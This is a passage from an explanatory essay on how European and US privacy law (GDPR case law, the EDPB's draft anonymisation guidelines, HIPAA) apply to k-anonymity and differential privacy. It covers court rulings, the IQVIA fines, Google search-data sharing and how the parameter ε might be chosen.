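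The attack on the hospital table is harder to fit into the recital. The attacker guessed "born in 1972" and doesn't know whether the guess worked, and no row of the published table belongs to one patient alone. A court might decide that nobody is reasonably likely to use this attack to identify a patient. Cohen's later attacks overcome this objection only for the methods and data they cover.

Even if a court accepted all four premises, they would show only that k-anonymity does not always anonymise data. A single kind of dataset on which it fails is enough to show that. A particular k-anonymous table might still be anonymous because it is coarse enough, but its publisher would have to show this without relying on k.

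There is no matching legal theorem in favour of differential privacy. Preventing singling out is necessary for anonymity, but Cohen and Nissim stress that it is not sufficient, because an attacker may also identify people through linkage or inference. The test for singling out is also deliberately lenient, so passing it is little evidence of protection against attackers with outside information. They conclude only that differential privacy "might provide the necessary level of protection".

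### The conflict with the Working Party

The Working Party's "No" for k-anonymity poses a problem for a definition that is supposed to reflect European law. Nissim objects to treating the official verdict as correct by definition and rejecting any model that contradicts it, because nobody could then show that k-anonymity fails, whatever attacks came to light. He wants claims that a technology meets a legal standard to be open to mathematical refutation, and notes that the Working Party doesn't seem to have supported its verdicts with a rigorous analysis.

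The two sides may also be answering different questions. The Working Party asked whether a reader can pick out one of k identical rows in the release, which is impossible. Cohen and Nissim ask whether the reader can write a description that matches exactly one person in the original data, and often the reader can. The opinion's definition is compatible with both questions because it refers to records "in the dataset" without specifying which dataset. Cohen and Nissim's question has the advantage of also applying to statistics and other releases without rows.

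The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines rename the first criterion. In 2021 Nissim had hoped that the EDPB would reconsider the verdicts on k-anonymity, but official practice did not change quickly. According to *Utilization of anonymization techniques to create an external control arm* (2023), Findata, the Finnish authority that regulates the use of health data for research, required k-anonymity with k = 5. The researchers started from this requirement and evaluated candidate methods with membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a person's record was in the data. They then chose a framework that adds a second privacy parameter, ε.

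### Linked records, rare descriptions and recipients

The assumption that records are independent is unrealistic, since relatives share addresses and genes and colleagues share employers. The case against k-anonymity still holds, because a method that fails on independent records doesn't work on all data. But the result for differential privacy is weaker. Suppose ten records belong to one family with a rare surname, all at the same address. A program with ε = 1 per person can reveal that the family is in the data, because the guarantee for all ten together is only ε = 10. An attacker can then add a condition that each relative has a one-in-ten chance of meeting, and so isolate one person with a probability of about 39%. Cohen and Nissim accept that their definition may not prevent singling out when records are not independent.

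The focus on negligible weights is hard to apply in practice because "negligible" describes a trend as datasets grow, and a regulator has one dataset of fixed size. In a dataset of 10,000 people, a description that fits one person in a million isolates someone by chance about 1% of the time. In a country of 80 million, it would fit about 80 people. The definition doesn't determine whether such a description is specific enough to count. The version with explicit parameters gives an answer for any dataset, but only after someone chooses the maximum weight, ε and δ. Someone also has to decide which population the weight refers to, since a diagnosis that is rare in a country may be common among the patients of one clinic.

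Another objection is that the definition does not take the recipient into account. The article *Anonymization* observes that Cohen and Nissim assess the program, as differential privacy does, rather than the data in their context. In *Bridging Policy, Regulation and Practice*, Hu, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues take a legal approach and try to reconcile the GDPR with the 2014 opinion by considering "contextual controls" as well as the techniques that alter the data.

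Suppose the hospital gives its k-anonymous table to one researcher, who may read it only in a secure room and has signed a contract not to identify anyone. The attack would work as well there as on a public website, but the researcher is much less likely to carry it out. Cohen and Nissim's reply covers only methods that are supposed to anonymise data regardless of who receives the data. Altman and colleagues likewise address tools that are claimed to anonymise arbitrary personal data, and say they want formal tools to support legal judgement, not replace it. The hospital could therefore accept the theorem and still argue that its table is anonymous in the researcher's hands, but it would need evidence about the room, the contract and the researcher's other sources of information.

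## Who might identify a person, and by what means

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, an organisation deciding whether people are identifiable considers only the "means reasonably likely to be used", in light of objective factors such as cost, time and the available technology. A hospital relies on this limit when it lets a researcher read its k-anonymous table in a secure room. A proof of differential privacy has no such limit and holds even if the attacker has endless time and computing power and knows every record except one.

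The law considers a narrower range of attackers than a formal privacy proof does. This helps an agency that has a strong proof, but it also lets an organisation call data anonymous without one if it can show that nobody likely to get hold of the data could identify anyone.

### From IP addresses to a failed bank

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has developed the test case by case. *Breyer* (2016) concerned German government websites that stored visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that internet providers assign to connections. The websites' operator could not identify a visitor from an address, but the visitor's provider could. The Court held that the addresses were personal data for the operator if it had a legal way to obtain the provider's information, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. A means of identification does not count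 if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

In *Scania* (2023), independent parts dealers wanted vehicle identification numbers from the truck manufacturer Scania. Such a number identifies a truck, but registration documents link it to the owner. The Court held that the number is personal data for a business that can reasonably make this link and, indirectly, for the manufacturer that supplies it.

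*OC v Commission* (2024) concerned a press release from the EU's anti-fraud office about fraud by an unnamed Greek scientist. The release gave the size of her grant and said that her father worked at the university that received it. According to the EDPB, the assessment of whether she could be identified had to cover at least the investigative journalists who would receive the release, who have better research skills than the average person. FERPA assumes a much weaker attacker, a "reasonable person in the school community".

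The leading case is now *EDPS v SRB*. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), it arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors. It collected their comments, replaced the names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to names. Some commenters complained that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed.

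Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises three holdings. Personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them. Data with codes in place of names are not always personal data from a recipient's perspective. The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data. The comments that the SRB shared with Deloitte could therefore be anonymous for Deloitte and personal for the SRB. The SRB knew who had written them, so it still had to name Deloitte as a recipient.

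### Whose perspective counts

The EDPB's draft guidelines build on this ruling and are meant to replace Opinion 05/2014. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes their approach as "relative" because anonymity depends on who holds the data and what that holder can realistically do. The consultation was open until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

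Under the draft, data are anonymous for an organisation if they do not relate to a person, or if the organisation cannot identify the person they relate to. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. If only one person on a street is both wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies them to anyone watching.

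Whether a person is identifiable usually depends on the data holder's own means, but not always. When a hospital sends coded patient records to an independent research institute, the institute's means count. When a shop sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on its behalf, the shop's means count for both the shop and the agency, so the shop can't avoid the GDPR by outsourcing the work.

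Holders also have to consider who might receive the data from them. If an organisation is reasonably likely to pass the data on, and it cannot rule out that the recipient could identify someone, the EDPB treats the data as personal for that transfer and for the recipient. As in *Scania*, the data also become personal indirectly for the organisation that passes them on. An agency that publishes a table on its website therefore has to consider whether almost anyone could identify a person from it.

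The draft removes one obstacle to treating differentially private results as anonymous. In 2014 the Working Party treated such results as personal data for as long as the controller kept the original records. The EDPB now accepts that data can be anonymous for some holders and not for others, and that anonymisation doesn't require deleting the originals. The county's noisy table could therefore be anonymous for its readers even though the agency still has every household's answers.

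### Which means count

An organisation can disregard a means of identification that is impossible or illegal, or that would take disproportionate effort. It cannot disregard one just because the recipient lacks the skill to use it, if the recipient could hire someone who has that skill. The EDPB expects cost to offer less protection over time. Most known techniques already run on ordinary hardware, and AI agents will probably make them cheaper and speed up the search for other information about a person.

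A recipient's lack of motive to identify people is also weak evidence that they won't. An organisation can hardly prove what a recipient wants, and motives change. People also identify others by accident, or because circumstances force them to. The hospital therefore can't rely much on the researcher's indifference to the patients' names. The EDPB does, however, let the assessor weigh the value of the identified data against the effort and risk involved in identification.

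Legal bans carry more weight, because the EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law. Evidence can overturn this assumption, for instance if nobody enforces the ban or people have broken it in comparable situations. In one EDPB example, a media company shares data with a public authority and keeps the information needed to identify people on its own servers. The authority will not hack the servers, so the data are anonymous for the authority. But criminals abroad have broken into the company's systems before, and they might also intercept the shared data. The data would not be anonymous for them, so the company decides to improve its security before testing again.

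A contract is not equivalent to a legal ban and can only complement technical measures, which should be "reliable, verifiable and enforceable". The secure room therefore supports the hospital's case more than the contract the researcher signed.

A proof of differential privacy doesn't depend on evidence about who might try to identify a person or by what means. The EDPB lists rogue employees, neighbours, unethical companies and foreign intelligence agencies among those who may be relevant. An agency that releases data with a small ε doesn't have to estimate what any of them know or could afford.

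The proof also suits the rule that a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If a method protects 9,999 patients but leaves one identifiable, the whole file counts as personal data unless the holder handles that patient's record separately. A measure of average risk could hide such a patient. Differential privacy applies the same ε to everyone, including the patient with the rarest disease, but δ must be chosen carefully because a program that publishes one random person's record can satisfy the definition if δ is too large.

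The EDPB recommends reassessing anonymous data periodically, because techniques improve and more information becomes available. If the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, the data become personal again. A correct proof of a formal privacy guarantee still holds despite these changes, but the agency would have to add up ε when it publishes more tables about the same people, and redo its assessment if somebody finds an error in its software.

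### The contextual and simplified approaches

The EDPB offers two ways to carry out the assessment. In the contextual approach, the organisation examines the means of each relevant party separately. This follows the legal test in full, but the organisation may overlook something that a party knows and wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous. In the simplified approach, the organisation ignores differences between the parties and asks whether anyone could identify a person. This risks treating anonymous data as personal. An organisation can start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual one if it finds a possible attack.

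An example in the draft shows how much reasoning the contextual approach can require. A research institute has deleted its original data but holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows these three details about a patient, and knows that the patient is in the table, could look up the diagnosis. The institute accepts that a mistake or a hack might one day leak the table. It concludes that no relevant party would know who is in the table, because the leak is extremely unlikely to reach patients' friends or relatives. That conclusion would be doubtful if a patient's disgruntled relative worked at the institute.

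Differential privacy fits the simplified approach better because its theorem holds whatever an attacker already knows. An agency could rely on the theorem alone if ε is small. At ε = 10, the guarantee is very weak, and the agency would also have to use the contextual approach to argue that real attackers know far less than the theorem allows for.

An organisation can use the simplified approach, which is not a separate legal standard, to show that its data are anonymous, but nobody else can use it to prove that the data are personal. Similarly, an organisation can use the FERPA game to show that it meets FERPA's privacy standard, but nobody else can use it to prove a violation.

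### Three criteria for a noisy table

Under either approach, data that meet three criteria count as anonymous. If the data fail one, the organisation has to analyse them further, and they may still turn out to be anonymous.

Data meet No Record Isolation if they contain no unique combination of values that relates to one person. An organisation can generally test this on the released data alone. Such a test favours the Working Party's side in the dispute about k-anonymity, because k identical rows contain no unique combination. But the rows would have to match in every field, because a record includes everything in the data about a person. A k-anonymous table with a different diagnosis in each row could fail.

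The EDPB would probably also discount Cohen and Nissim's 2020 attack as not effective enough. In the EDPB's example, somebody infers the salaries of a large workforce and gets one right with significant confidence, but cannot tell whose it is, so the technique doesn't violate the criteria. The 2020 attack has the same weakness, but Cohen's later attacks do not. The draft also weakens the "legal corollary" against k-anonymity, because it does not automatically treat a table that permits record isolation as personal data.

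A table of counts has no rows for individuals, but a count of 1 can still point to one person. Suppose the county table shows one woman over 90 on a certain block. With ε = 1 and rounding to whole numbers, a published count is exact only about 39% of the time, so the true count may well be zero or more than one. With ε = 10, it is exact more than 99% of the time, and the agency could hardly argue that the noise had kept it from isolating her.

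The No Linkage criterion concerns matching records with other data about the same people, as Sweeney did with the voter list. It applies mainly to individual records, so a table of noisy counts should pass. Artificial records need more care, because a reader can try to match them with real people. The EDPB warns that it is usually hard to tell whether inaccuracies are large enough to prevent linkage, since noisy data can leak information in unexpected ways. This is a fair criticism of noise chosen by eye, but differential privacy puts a known limit on how much one person's real record can affect the artificial ones.

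The hardest test for a noisy table to pass is No Inference. Data fail it if someone can draw a conclusion from them that is both specific and meaningful. A specific conclusion concerns one identified or identifiable person. A meaningful one must also be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, depend on the released data, and go beyond what general knowledge or data about the population at large would show. A bank does not draw a meaningful inference when it learns from old loan records which customers tend to default and applies the pattern to a new applicant. The same is true of an insurer that applies a general finding about smokers to an individual smoker.

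Publishing counts instead of records is not enough to meet the legal standard. Suppose the research institute published only the number of cases of each disease by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. If a patient were the only person in her group, anyone who knew she was in the data could still learn her diagnosis. If the institute added noise to the counts so that ε = 1 for a change in one patient's record, a reader who thought it 50% likely that she had diabetes could become at most 73% sure.

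Whether 73% is too high depends on the draft's comparison of results with and without a person's data. The EDPB explains in a footnote that an inference counts against the released data only if they lead to a "significantly different" belief, one "on which an action could turn", but it gives no figure. Suppose an insurer rejects applicants it thinks are more than 60% likely to have diabetes. With ε = 0.1, a table can raise the insurer's belief from 50% to at most 52.5%, which doesn't change its decision. But the table could raise a belief of 59% to about 61%, and the insurer would then reject the applicant. A test based on actions can therefore give different answers for the same ε, depending on what the insurer believed beforehand.

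Like differential privacy, the comparison has a gap. For the six relatives who all have a hereditary disease or all lack it, removing Alice's record barely changes what a reader concludes about her, because the other relatives' records still reveal whether she has it. One footnote attributes such a conclusion to data about the population at large. Another defines that population as a large group about whom somebody has generalised from a sample, which hardly describes a family of six, and a regulator could follow either footnote.

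The EDPB's discussion of inference doesn't mention differential privacy or set a value for ε. digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB* notes that the guidelines don't specify when to use differential privacy, k-anonymity or other methods. An agency can make a good case that a noisy table with a small ε passes all three criteria, but it has to supply its own justification for that value.

### Sharing Google's search data

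The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, requires Google to give rival search engines data about what people search for and which results they see and click. Google must anonymise any personal data first. According to a recital, anonymisation should not substantially reduce the data's quality or usefulness. In July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act, ordered measures for sharing the data. Critics say these measures conflict with the European Data Protection Board's guidance on anonymisation.

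Search data are hard to anonymise. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. *The New York Times* identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, from her searches about her town and people with her surname. Under the draft, all of her searches would form one record, which would plainly be unique. If the user numbers were removed, her searches would no longer be linked to each other, but a single search can still contain a full name and a disease.

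Sharing only searches that enough people have made does not stop an attacker who can create many accounts. If the minimum is 30 users, the attacker could create 29 accounts and use each to search for Alice's name together with a rare disease. If the search then appears in the data, somebody else must have made it too. Google's terms might forbid such accounts, but that ban would only be contractual, and the method requires few resources.

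Differential privacy would weaken this attack. If Google added Laplace noise with ε = 1 to each count before applying the minimum, the search would appear with a probability of 50% if one other person had made it and 18% if nobody had. Seeing it would raise the attacker's odds that someone had made it by a factor of only 2.7. This assumes that each user contributes one search. If each contributed up to 100, the noise would have to be 100 times as large. Google would then have to raise the minimum from 30 to about 2,900 to keep the chance of publishing a search that only one person made as low as before.

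Rivals would then lose nearly all rare searches, which are much of what they need, since they already see plenty of common searches themselves. There could therefore be pressure to rely on contracts and controlled access instead of heavy changes to the data. The contextual approach in the draft could allow this if few companies receive the data and Google can verify how they handle it. A promise not to identify anyone would not be enough on its own. The critics' charge is strongest where individual searches remain recognisable and a contract has to make up for that, rather than add to technical protection that would already be adequate.

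### The IQVIA fines

IQVIA, a health data company, has made the argument from *EDPS v SRB* to two regulators, and both rejected it. Its Italian database held the records of about a million patients of 800 family doctors. IQVIA paid for an add-on to the doctors' software that extracted the records, and the doctors received the software free (Rijo, 2026, *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*). IQVIA used the database for studies that pharmaceutical companies requested, and gave them the results as aggregated reports.

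The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined IQVIA €7 million on September 23, 2026. Each patient in the database had a permanent code that linked their diagnoses, prescriptions, examinations and vaccinations over the years. According to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the authority found that this code could be used with details such as year of birth, sex and location to single out patients and potentially re-identify them by reasonably available means. The database also directly identified about 3,370 patients.

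Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, reports that IQVIA supported its case with a risk assessment based on k-anonymity, which produced a risk value of 3 that the company described as low. The Garante objected that k-anonymity considers only some of the attributes and can leave a risk of singling out. It also held that the ability to re-identify people is enough, whether or not the company means to use it, which agrees with the EDPB's caution about motive.

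The Garante also rejected the comparison with Deloitte. IQVIA had chosen the add-on, paid the software company and owned the database, so the authority treated it as the controller from the moment the data left the doctor's practice. On this reasoning, a company can't design a system for collecting identifiable records and then claim to be an outsider who receives only codes. Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports that the company reserved the right to appeal.

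The French regulator CNIL had reached a similar result in May, when it fined IQVIA's French subsidiary €5 million over two databases covering tens of millions of people. According to CNIL's *Health data* (2026), the company cited the SRB judgment to argue that the data were anonymous. CNIL disagreed because each patient had a unique identifier, the data were very detailed and someone could combine them with public information. It added that IQVIA had never disputed before the judgment that the data were personal, and had applied for permission to process them.

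The Garante appears stricter than the EDPB's draft on one point. In Hennis's account, the Garante treats data that fail any one of the tests for singling out, linkability and inference as not anonymous, whereas the draft requires further analysis. The draft's approach probably wouldn't have helped IQVIA, given how much the database contained about each patient.

A proof of differential privacy for the aggregated reports would not have prevented either fine. It might have shown that the reports were anonymous to the pharmaceutical companies, but the regulators objected to the detailed records that IQVIA itself held. Producing anonymous data from personal data also requires a legal basis, and the Garante found that IQVIA lacked an appropriate one.

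The Garante gave the company 120 days either to comply, if it wants to continue, or to leave the anonymisation to the doctors. Differential privacy could be useful if the doctors do it. Suppose each of the 800 doctors counts their patients with a disease that affects 1% of people, adds noise with ε = 1 and sends only the result. Each doctor has about 12 such patients, so a single count would be fairly inaccurate. The errors would largely cancel in the national total, which would typically be within about 40 of the true figure of 10,000. But IQVIA could not follow individual patients from one prescription to the next, which was the main purpose of the permanent code.

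### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed writing the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person with the means it was reasonably likely to use. Under the most disputed sentence, information would not become personal for an organisation "merely because a potential subsequent recipient has means" to identify someone.

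A data broker might hold coded medical records that it cannot trace to anyone and sell them to an insurer that can. Under *Scania* and the EDPB's draft, the records are indirectly personal for the broker too. The disputed sentence could have freed the broker from the GDPR. An article in the National Law Review accepts that the wording could weaken data protection, as the authorities had warned, but argues that this is a drafting problem and no reason to abandon the whole proposal.

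In October 2026, as White reported, the member states decided to keep the existing definition in their negotiating position. The European Parliament also helps decide the final text, so the case law and the current definition still apply for now. The proposed change would have made little difference to a publisher of differentially private tables, because the proof already covers every later recipient. It would mainly have helped companies that hold detailed records under codes without such a proof.

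## How small a risk is small enough

HIPAA tolerates a "very small" risk of identification and the EDPB's draft an "insignificant" likelihood, but neither gives a figure. A hospital that has proved ε = 1 for a table about its patients can use that result to help calculate how large a particular risk can be, but somebody still has to decide which risk the legal wording refers to and whether the law tolerates a risk of that size.

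### HIPAA's list

The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services wrote HIPAA's Privacy Rule and publishes guidance on the rule's two methods of de-identification. One method, called safe harbor, requires removing eighteen kinds of identifiers of patients and of their relatives, employers and household members. These are names; places smaller than a state, apart from most three-digit ZIP codes; dates other than years, and ages over 89; telephone and fax numbers; email, web and IP addresses; social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers; vehicle and device identifiers; fingerprints and other biometric identifiers; full-face photographs; and any other unique number, characteristic or code.

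HHS reads the list strictly. A file with patients' initials or the last four digits of their Social Security numbers fails, and "January 1, 2009" must be shortened to "2009".

The holder must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining data to identify a patient. A hospital has such knowledge if a record gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university, or if the recipient has a table for identifying the patients and has told the hospital so. Knowing about studies of re-identification is not enough, so a hospital could know about Cohen's attacks on k-anonymity and still rely on the list.

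Some statistics need neither method. In HHS's example, a report of only the average age of a health plan's members is not protected information, because nobody could reasonably use it to identify a member. A hospital could argue the same for a noisy total that covers a whole county, even though the list requires removing counties. The argument is much weaker for a count of patients of one age and sex in one district, and the hospital would probably need an expert to release that count.

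### HIPAA's expert

The expert needs no particular degree or certificate. HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, would look at the person's training and their experience de-identifying health data. A specialist in differential privacy could qualify. A proof alone would not satisfy the rule, because the expert has to determine that the risk is very small. The expert must also document the methods and results that justify this conclusion, and the office can ask to see the documentation.

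HHS does not prescribe a method, but it suggests considering how consistently a feature recurs for the same patient, whether it appears in sources that also give names, and how far it distinguishes the patient from others. A birth date is risky in all three respects, whereas blood glucose readings vary and seldom appear outside health care with a name attached. The price of the other sources also matters. According to the guidance, a voter list was free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so an expert might consider the same data riskier in North Carolina, even though a program's ε is the same in both states.

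Some experts put a time limit on their conclusions because technology and the available data change. Experts also try to keep data useful, but the HHS guidance says that usefulness does not determine whether the data meet the standard. This rules out a common argument for a large ε. Even if only ε = 10 would preserve the statistics that researchers want, the expert still has to show that the risk at that value is very small.

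### Thresholds in use

HHS declines to give a universal number for "very small", but some agencies have chosen numbers for their own purposes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the part of HHS that runs the Medicare insurance programme, sets 11 as the smallest patient count that researchers may publish from its data. The European Medicines Agency, which publishes clinical trial reports that drug companies submit, recommends a maximum re-identification probability of 0.09 for each participant.

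The two figures are related, because 1/11 is about 0.09. As Blanco-Justicia and colleagues explain, k-anonymity limits the risk of re-identification to 1/k. An attacker who knows that Alice is in a group of 11 matching records, and has no other clue, has a 9% chance of picking hers. The American threshold applies to the number of people represented by a published number, and the European one applies to the chance that an attempted match is correct. Neither includes the chance that someone attempts a match. An expert who put that chance at one in ten could multiply it by the 9% and report a risk of 0.9%.

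HHS's guidance mentions another measure, the share of people whose details are unique. About 0.04% of U.S. residents share their combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code with no one else. Safe harbor generally lets holders keep these fields, so an expert might treat 0.04% as a benchmark, although HHS does not endorse it as one. That figure would be an average over the whole population, and the three fields could be enough to correctly match any of the more than 100,000 people who make up the 0.04%.

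### One patient in a group of eleven

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients, and the number with diabetes, for each combination of age band, sex and district. Alice is in the smallest group, which has 11 patients. In one version of the table, all the figures are exact, while in the other, the hospital keeps the group sizes exact but adds Laplace noise with ε = 1 to the number of diabetes cases. The guarantee then covers a change in one patient's diagnosis.

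A reader who knows that Alice is in the group initially thinks each patient has a 10% chance of having diabetes, independently of the others.

| What the reader wants or knows | Exact table | Table with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to guess which of the 11 patients is Alice | 9% | 9% |
| Knows only that Alice is in the group, and the table shows 3 cases | 27% sure she has diabetes | 18% |
| Knows only that Alice is in the group, and all 11 patients have diabetes | 100% | At most 23% |
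| Knows the other ten diagnoses, and Alice has diabetes | 100% | At most 23% |

The exact table meets the threshold of 11 patients per group in every row but can still reveal Alice's diagnosis. Even Medicare's stricter rule, which would suppress a count of 3 cases, would allow the hospital to print that 11 out of 11 patients have diabetes. The noisy table limits what the reader learns about Alice's diagnosis, but it is less accurate. About one time in seven, the noise moves the count by two or more, which is a lot for a group of 11. The 23% limit would also not hold for a reader who thought the patients' diagnoses were linked, as in the case of the six relatives.

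The first row shows why a re-identification probability can't be converted directly into an ε. The probability is 9% for both tables, although one has ε = 1 and the other has no finite ε. Even if Alice were alone in her group and the chance of matching her were 100%, the noise would still limit what the reader could learn about her diagnosis.

A risk limit can be converted to a value of ε only after someone decides what the reader wants to know and already believes. Suppose an expert applies the one-in-eleven limit to the reader's belief that Alice has diabetes. A reader who starts at 1% stays within the limit if ε is at most 2.3. The maximum ε falls to 0.64 for a reader who starts at 5% and to 0.14 for one who starts at 8%. No ε works for a reader who starts at 10%, because that belief already exceeds the limit.

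Repeated releases make the difference larger. If the exact table shows 11 patients and 3 cases in February, then 12 patients and 4 cases in March, anyone who knows that only Alice was added learns that she has diabetes. Both tables meet the threshold. With noise, the March table can raise the reader's belief that she has diabetes to at most 23%. The hospital can also add up the ε of its monthly tables and cap the yearly total, whereas checking each table against a minimum group size doesn't detect the risk from combining them. HHS expects an expert who approves several datasets to check that a recipient can't combine them, and allows the expert to base this conclusion on "a technical proof".

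### The values that organisations choose

Values of ε in real deployments vary widely. GovTech Singapore, the Singapore government's technology agency, describes monthly LinkedIn reports on which employers were hiring most. Each report used ε = 4.8, which adds up to 14.4 over three months. One report could multiply an attacker's odds by up to about 120, and three reports could multiply them by up to about 1.8 million. Older figures in a review by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues include 6 to 43 for Apple and up to 9 for RAPPOR, Google's system for collecting data from users' devices.

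Academic papers also differ on what value of ε is acceptable. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* cites one that used ε = 0.1 and another that called anything below 10 acceptable. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found an even wider range in industry and judged that companies disclose too little about their settings.

In the 2023 draft of their NIST guidelines, Near and colleagues described ε of 1 or less as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. They noted that many deployments use values between 1 and 20, and that in experiments, values near the top of that range do not always protect people.

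The draft arranges what evaluators should check in a pyramid, where each level depends on those below it. The top level contains ε and the privacy unit. The middle levels cover the correctness of the algorithm, the accuracy and bias of its results, and the security of the software, including side channels such as a running time that depends on secret data. The lowest levels cover who can access the original data, which parties must be trusted, and how the organisation collects the data. A vendor with ε = 1 and a badly protected database would therefore fail the evaluation.

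In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 12 differential privacy experts what a privacy label, similar to a food nutrition label, should disclose. The experts agreed that it should include privacy parameters such as ε, and seven said that people often overlook the privacy unit. The values of ε the experts suggested ranged from 0.001 to 20, and five experts considered values of 4 or below common or ideal. One said anything above 10 is "basically no privacy", while another thought 20 might be acceptable for data with many variables.

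A regulator should not simply copy such ranges. One expert, for example, suggested a δ of 1/√n, which is 1% for a dataset of 10,000 people. Even with a δ of 1/n, here a hundred times smaller, a program could publish somebody's full record every time it runs and still satisfy the guarantee. The study covered a small group, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts and a specialist mailing list, and Dibia and colleagues say research with legal and regulatory experts is still needed.

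Public registries could show the values of ε that organizations choose. NIST's *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* proposes a shared database that would help regulators compare a new deployment with earlier ones. Howarth, who works on the project at NIST, planned to launch it around August 2026. OpenDP, an open-source software project, already runs a registry, and cautions that there are few guidelines for choosing ε and that the right value often depends on context. A registry can show that a hospital's ε is typical, but a typical ε may still carry more risk than the law allows.

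### Deriving ε from a stated risk

A regulator could instead state the tolerated risk and let each organisation calculate its own ε. It might decide, for example, that no release may change anyone's belief about a patient by more than s, whatever that person believed beforehand. From the limit that Kazan and colleagues derived, the largest permissible ε is

2 × ln((1 + s) / (1 − s))

If s is ten percentage points, or 0.1, ε can be at most about 0.4. The reader whose belief changes most would go from 45% to 55%. The regulator would be choosing a quantity a judge can understand, but the calculation leaves out what readers learn about Alice from other people's data.

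*Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023) focuses on risk to the people who are actually in the dataset. It argues that because ε covers every possible dataset, it is hard for a data holder to tell what a given value means for its own patients. This approach could suit HIPAA's expert, who also looks for the most vulnerable record. But if the hospital chooses ε by looking at confidential records, the choice itself can reveal something about them.

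Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci (2025), in *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off*, object that research on choosing ε usually ignores the decisions that give it meaning. The holder must also choose which dataset to protect, what the privacy unit is, which variables to protect and how to measure the protection. This is a serious problem for a company free to choose all of these, but a law can settle some of them. HIPAA, for instance, makes the patient the privacy unit.

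### Whether a large ε means anything

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argue that a large ε makes the guarantee meaningless. They cite Dwork's recommendation to keep ε at 1 or below, and a report that another of the method's inventors considered values as high as 14 pointless. If ε is large, they say, the organisation is only adding noise and has to measure the actual protection by experiment, as statisticians did before. They add that every value of k in k-anonymity has a meaning, since the risk is at most 1/k. This comparison overstates the protection k-anonymity gives, because 1/k describes only the chance of finding the right record.

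The main reply is that the worst case overstates the real risk. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Ted imagines a model that predicts the length of hospital stays and is useful only at ε = 42. Better mathematics might show that the same program has ε = 21. A closer look might then show that the guarantee is ε = 7 for each visit and ε = 2 for each diagnosis, and that 75% of patients made only one visit. The hospital could also hire specialists to attack the model and see how much they recover.

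The closer look is of limited help under HIPAA because the formal limit is weak even for patients with a single visit. At ε = 7, a reader's confidence in a guess about such a patient can still rise from 10% to over 99%. Attack tests provide better evidence because HIPAA's standard concerns what an anticipated recipient could do, not what a worst-case attacker could. But a failed attack doesn't show that a better one would fail, so an expert who relies on it has good reason to put a time limit on the conclusion.

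Ted also argues that the usual alternative to a large ε is a method such as k-anonymity, which has no finite ε. If someone later breaks the differentially private program, the hospital can lower ε until the formal guarantee is meaningful again, whereas raising k may not stop the attack. This is a good reason to prefer differential privacy when both methods preserve the data equally well. But it does not show that the risk is very small, because a release can be safer than the alternative and still be unlawful.

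### Who should set the number

Legislators are better placed to decide whom the law protects, and from what, than to set a maximum ε. There is an argument for letting them set it. Harvard's engineering school reports Dwork's view that using differential privacy is always a policy decision, not a technical one. A smaller ε makes public statistics less accurate, and elected representatives can weigh that loss against the gain in privacy on behalf of everyone affected. But statutes are slow to change, and the calculation of ε is still improving. When Ted applied a tighter formula to his list of real deployments, several published values fell although nobody had changed the programs. A statutory maximum of 10 could therefore make a release unlawful one year and lawful the next.

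A regulator can set different values for different kinds of data and revise them as attacks improve. HHS did something similar when it wrote a threshold of 20,000 inhabitants into the safe harbor rule. Near and colleagues' draft called for a standard that prescribes parameter settings, so that organisations could have their systems certified. The danger is that a regulator adopts whatever value the industry already uses. NIST quotes Howarth as saying that the balance between privacy and usefulness has "no simple answer" and that organisations must find it each time they apply the method.

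The argument for letting an expert decide is that the expert knows the dataset and its likely recipients. However, Dibia and colleagues' experts suggested values that would multiply an attacker's odds by anything from 1.001 to 485 million. A hospital also chooses its own expert, so it can look for a lenient one.

A court can question the expert under oath about their reasoning and consider an actual injury. But courts usually act after the release, when nobody can withdraw the data, and different courts may accept different levels of risk. Patients also can't sue under HIPAA itself, so few such cases would reach a judge.

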